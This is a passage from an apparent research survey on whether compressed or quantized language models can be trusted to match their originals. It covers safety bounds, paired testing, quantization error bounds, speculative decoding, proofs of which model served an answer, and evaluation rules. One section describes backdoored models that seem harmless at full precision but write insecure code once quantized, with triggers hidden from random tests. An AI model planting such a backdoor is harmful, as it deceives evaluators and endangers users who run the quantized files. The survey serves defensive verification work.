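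*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of statistics to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a single prompt when it picks its tokens at random. The paper's main result is a lower bound that needs no statistical confidence level, only a classifier that labels texts as harmful. If the first three tokens of a response have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 and already form a harmful text, the probability of harm is at least their product, 0.1%. The method searches for such openings and adds up their probabilities. Because the total is only a lower bound, it can prove that a compressed model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

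Exact agreement is a realistic goal mainly for narrow decisions. In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) tested eleven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on whether to accept or reject information extracted from a patient's record. They used 1,250 decisions to find how large a lead the quantized model's top answer needs before it can be trusted, and another 1,250 to test the result. Below this threshold, the 16-bit original decides instead. The thresholds hold only for similar patients and allow a chosen rate of disagreement, usually 5%. CoMPAQt uses thresholds in the same way for small classifiers but proves that they hold for every input.

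With ordinary rounding to 8 bits, every quantized model could make at least 99.8% of the decisions itself. At 4 bits, the share ranged from 0% to 94%, and medical models derived from the same original spanned that whole range. NF4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values, raised the share to between 82% and 100%. It also cut the peak memory of Qwen2.5-72B from 146 GB to 43 GB, but the original must remain available somewhere for the undecided cases.

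A limit on a compressed model's overall disagreement with the original can hide a much higher rate for one type of decision. Overall disagreement stayed below 4% for every model, but 17.4% of the rejections by the NF4 version of OpenBioLLM-70B differed from the original's decisions. Lazem and Teahan therefore recommend a separate threshold for each type of decision. Under this rule, three of the models had to send every rejection to the original.

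Average accuracy doesn't show how many individual answers change when a model is compressed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, collected from public test records. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, but a median of 12% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

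To show that two accuracies differ by less than a margin $m$, Singh recommends giving both models the same questions and testing the paired results. If exactly one of the models is right on a share $d$ of the questions, the test needs about

$$n = d\left(\frac{2.49}{m}\right)^2$$

questions for an 80% chance of success when the true accuracies are equal. With $d = 0.12$ and a margin of 2 points, that is 1,855 questions. A margin of 1 point takes four times as many.

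### Error bounds for quantization algorithms

A mathematical bound on the quantization error would not depend on the choice of test prompts. Most of the theory concerns GPTQ, a widely used algorithm that quantizes a trained model one layer at a time. After rounding each weight, GPTQ adjusts the layer's unrounded weights so that the layer's output on sample texts, called the calibration data, changes as little as possible.

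Suppose a neuron has two weights of 0.4, its two inputs are always equal, and the weights must be rounded to whole numbers. Plain rounding turns both weights into 0, so the output falls from 0.8 times the input to 0. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0, adds the missing 0.4 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.8 to 1. The error is therefore 0.2 times the input instead of 0.8.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Post-Training Quantization*, bound this error for a neuron with $N$ weights $w$, which GPTQ replaces with $q$:

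$$\|Xw - Xq\| \le \frac{\delta\sqrt{N}}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\|X\|_F^2}{N} + \lambda}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the quantization step, $X$ contains the calibration inputs with one column per weight, $\|X\|_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The bound for plain rounding replaces the second square root with the largest factor by which $X$ can stretch any vector. If all the columns are equal, as in the example, and $\lambda$ is negligible, GPTQ's bound is smaller than the one for plain rounding by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, which is 64 for a neuron with 4,096 weights.

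This bound assumes that the rounded weights can be any whole number of steps, but 4 bits allow only 16 values, such as −8 to 7. If GPTQ's adjustments move a weight from 6.8 to 9.3, it is clamped to 7, an error of 2.3 steps instead of at most 0.5. *OptRot* (2025) gives this as the reason a worst-case bound is harder to prove for GPTQ than for plain rounding. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) showed that GPTQ, run from the last weight to the first, is identical to a known algorithm for finding nearby points on a lattice. That gives a tight bound for one layer, but again only if no weight needs clamping.

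Even tight bounds for single layers become loose for a whole model. If layer $k$ adds an error of $r_k$ and each later layer $s$ can multiply an error by up to $a_s$, the error after $L$ layers is at most

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L} r_k \prod_{s=k+1}^{L} a_s.$$

*Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (Xu, 2026) proves a bound of this type for transformers. If each of 64 layers adds an error of 1 and multiplies earlier errors by at most 1.1, the bound on the total error is about 4,400, compared with 64 if earlier errors did not grow.

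Real errors grow much more slowly. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits and found that the error each layer adds tends to partly cancel the error from earlier layers. In an untrained copy of the model, rounding changed the weights by about the same proportion, but the final error was 5.5 times as large. Removing this cancellation from half of the trained model's layers almost tripled its relative error. Quantization lowered the trained model's average accuracy over six benchmarks by only 0.43 points, but it changed the most likely next token at 8% to 13% of positions.

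A worst-case bound cannot rely on this cancellation because it does not always happen. *LoopQuant* (2026) examines transformers that pass their data through the same layers several times. With conventional quantization to 4-bit weights and activations, errors built up until they were larger than the correct values in some layers.

Cancellation also complicates methods that correct inherited errors. Suppose two layers each multiply by 1, and rounding changes the first factor to 1.25 and the second to 0.8. The result is still exactly 1. A method that corrects the first error will aim for a second factor of 0.8. If rounding again lowers it by 0.2, the factor becomes 0.6 and the result 0.75. Guo (2026) used examples of this kind in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* to refute a published guarantee that such corrections never increase the error. Guo proved that the corrections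 help on average in purely linear networks when the rounding errors are suitably random, but found counterexamples with ReLUs and with a limited range of weights. On two models with 8 billion parameters, which Guo's theorems don't cover, correcting half of the inherited error helped in every test.

### Letting the original check every token

Speculative decoding gives a much stronger guarantee because the original model stays in use. A faster draft model, which can be a quantized copy, proposes several tokens, and the original checks them all in one pass. According to *Lossless but Not Free* (2026), a round with $K$ proposals takes $K$ passes of the draft model and one of the original, and produces between 1 and $K+1$ tokens.

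With greedy decoding, the original model keeps the draft model's proposed tokens until one differs from its own most likely token, then substitutes its own. With random sampling, it accepts a proposed token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the original and the draft assign to that token. After a rejection, it samples a replacement from the tokens with $p > q$, with probability proportional to $p - q$.

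Suppose the original model gives tokens A and B probabilities of 60% and 40%, while the draft model gives them 80% and 20%. The draft proposes A 80% of the time, and the original accepts three quarters of these proposals, so an accepted A makes up 60% of the output. The original accepts every proposed B, which adds another 20%. The remaining 20% are rejected A's, which the original always replaces with B. The output is therefore 60% A and 40% B, matching the original's probabilities. *TokenSwift* (2025) contains a short proof that this always works, and *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) points out that it works however much the draft differs from the original, so even a malicious draft could only slow the system down.

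The guarantee holds except for floating-point rounding differences, which arise because checking several tokens at once can change the order of additions. *SpecPilot* (2026) reports that where rounding first changed a token, the two candidates' probabilities differed by a factor of at most about 1.26. The check must use the original model's exact weights. If the checking model is also quantized, a token can change even when the original model strongly prefers it.

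The method stores a separate 4-bit draft alongside the 16-bit original, which takes 20 bits per weight, so a device too small for the original can't use it. *From Quarter to All* (2025) addresses the extra storage by sharing parameters between the two. The method generates text about twice as fast as the original alone if the draft's token matches the original's 90% of the time and a 4-bit pass takes a quarter as long as a 16-bit one. Under these assumptions, a round with four proposals produces about 4.1 tokens on average and takes as long as two 16-bit passes.

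### Proving which model produced an answer

Users of a hosted model usually can't tell which version they are getting. *NanoZK* (2026) lists aggressive quantization as one way a provider could cut costs without telling anyone, and says that only contracts deter this today.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that a particular set of weights produced an answer, without revealing the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system that supports DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The system's proofs take no longer to check for larger models. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) puts the time needed to create a zero-knowledge proof at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of LLaMA-2. At 500 seconds per token, proving a 200-token answer would take about 28 hours.

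Replay takes far less computation. An auditor who has the weights runs the finished answer through the model and compares the intermediate values with the provider's record. *TOPLOC* (2025) reduces the storage for these records by a factor of more than 1,000. The comparison normally has to allow for rounding differences, but an integer-only model such as Solberg's would have to match exactly. Auditors can also compare the answer with a reference run that uses the same random choices. This test distinguished 4-bit versions from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. An 8-bit version would presumably be harder to detect.

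A model's answer can be harmful even when the proof of execution is valid. The proof is useful when a team has tested one exact version of the model, because it shows that users are getting that version.

### Formal proofs for very small transformers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the largest of several numbers and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. A compact proof starts from an explanation of how the weights solve the task and bounds how much the rest of the model can interfere. This avoids running every input, which for ten numbers with 64 possible values each would mean about $10^{18}$ combinations.

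Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the model, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that small errors with no recognizable structure accumulated. Quantization would add rounding errors, which probably have no helpful structure either.

Later work has applied verification to single layers of real language models. Researchers often explain such a layer by training a more readable network to imitate it. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used verifiers to bound how far these imitations can differ from GPT-2's layers when synonyms replace words in the input. Retraining one imitation with verification in mind lowered the proved bound by about 90%. But only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features it detected in a sentence were guaranteed to stay among the strongest after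 such changes. The same technique could in principle compare a layer with its quantized version. Still, Ladner and Althoff had to estimate each layer's possible inputs separately, because verifiers can't yet track them through the whole model.

### Models that misbehave only after quantization

Random tests of the full-precision model don't protect against someone who designs it to pass them. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) showed that a model can appear harmless at full precision and misbehave once a user quantizes it. In one example, the full-precision model wrote secure code 82.6% of the time and its 8-bit version less than 3% of the time. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) presents a newer attack of the same kind. Many users download full-precision files from a public site and quantize them themselves, so the version they run may be untested.

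A few dozen coding tasks would have revealed the problem with the 8-bit model in that example. Misbehavior triggered only by one rare phrase would be much harder to find, because random prompts would almost never contain the phrase. Only a guarantee that covers every permitted input could rule out such behavior.

### What developers publish and what rules require

Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. They came from research papers, official model cards and software vendors' documentation. None specified in advance how large a difference would still count as equal, and ten used only words such as "negligible". None included the models' individual answers on the tasks it relied on, so outsiders could not run a paired test. Singh does not call any of the claims false, and the sample is too small to represent the field.

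Published scores also depend on the program that grades the answers. In one of Singh's tests, changing how that program extracted the final answer raised a model's score on school mathematics from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the model's text was the same. Comparing the scores of an original model and its compressed version therefore means little unless the same program graded both.

In objective IMP-06, EASA asks for evidence about the model as deployed, but only in aviation. For compressed language models, researchers have so far set their own limits. Lazem and Teahan chose their 5% limit, and Singh chose the audit's 2-point margin. If *NanoZK* is right that only contracts deter silent quantization, hosting companies have no general legal duty to prove which version of a model they run.

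### A new model or the same one?

Good evidence supports treating each compressed version as a new model. Results for one version are a poor guide to another's, as the range from 0% to 94% at 4 bits shows. The software also matters. LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method that saves memory, produced degenerate text on two 70-billion-parameter models that had tolerated plain 8-bit rounding well. When Singh compared two 4-bit methods, changing only the sample of calibration texts changed which method scored better in 5 of 8 cases.

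However, a developer may release one model in many formats, and repeating every evaluation for each would take a lot of work. With careful 8-bit rounding, most results would barely change. Results for the original model also reduce the number of questions needed to test a compressed version. For a margin of 2 points, a paired comparison typically needs 1,855 questions, compared with 7,722 if the two models' results are treated as unrelated.

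Reusing the original model's evaluation for average performance on ordinary prompts seems reasonable after a paired test on the exact files and software that users will run. Tests for rare or deliberately provoked behavior, such as whether the model refuses dangerous requests, are worth repeating on every version, because an important change in that behavior can be too small to affect an average. If the model comes from an untrusted source, its full-precision results should not be treated as evidence about the compressed version.
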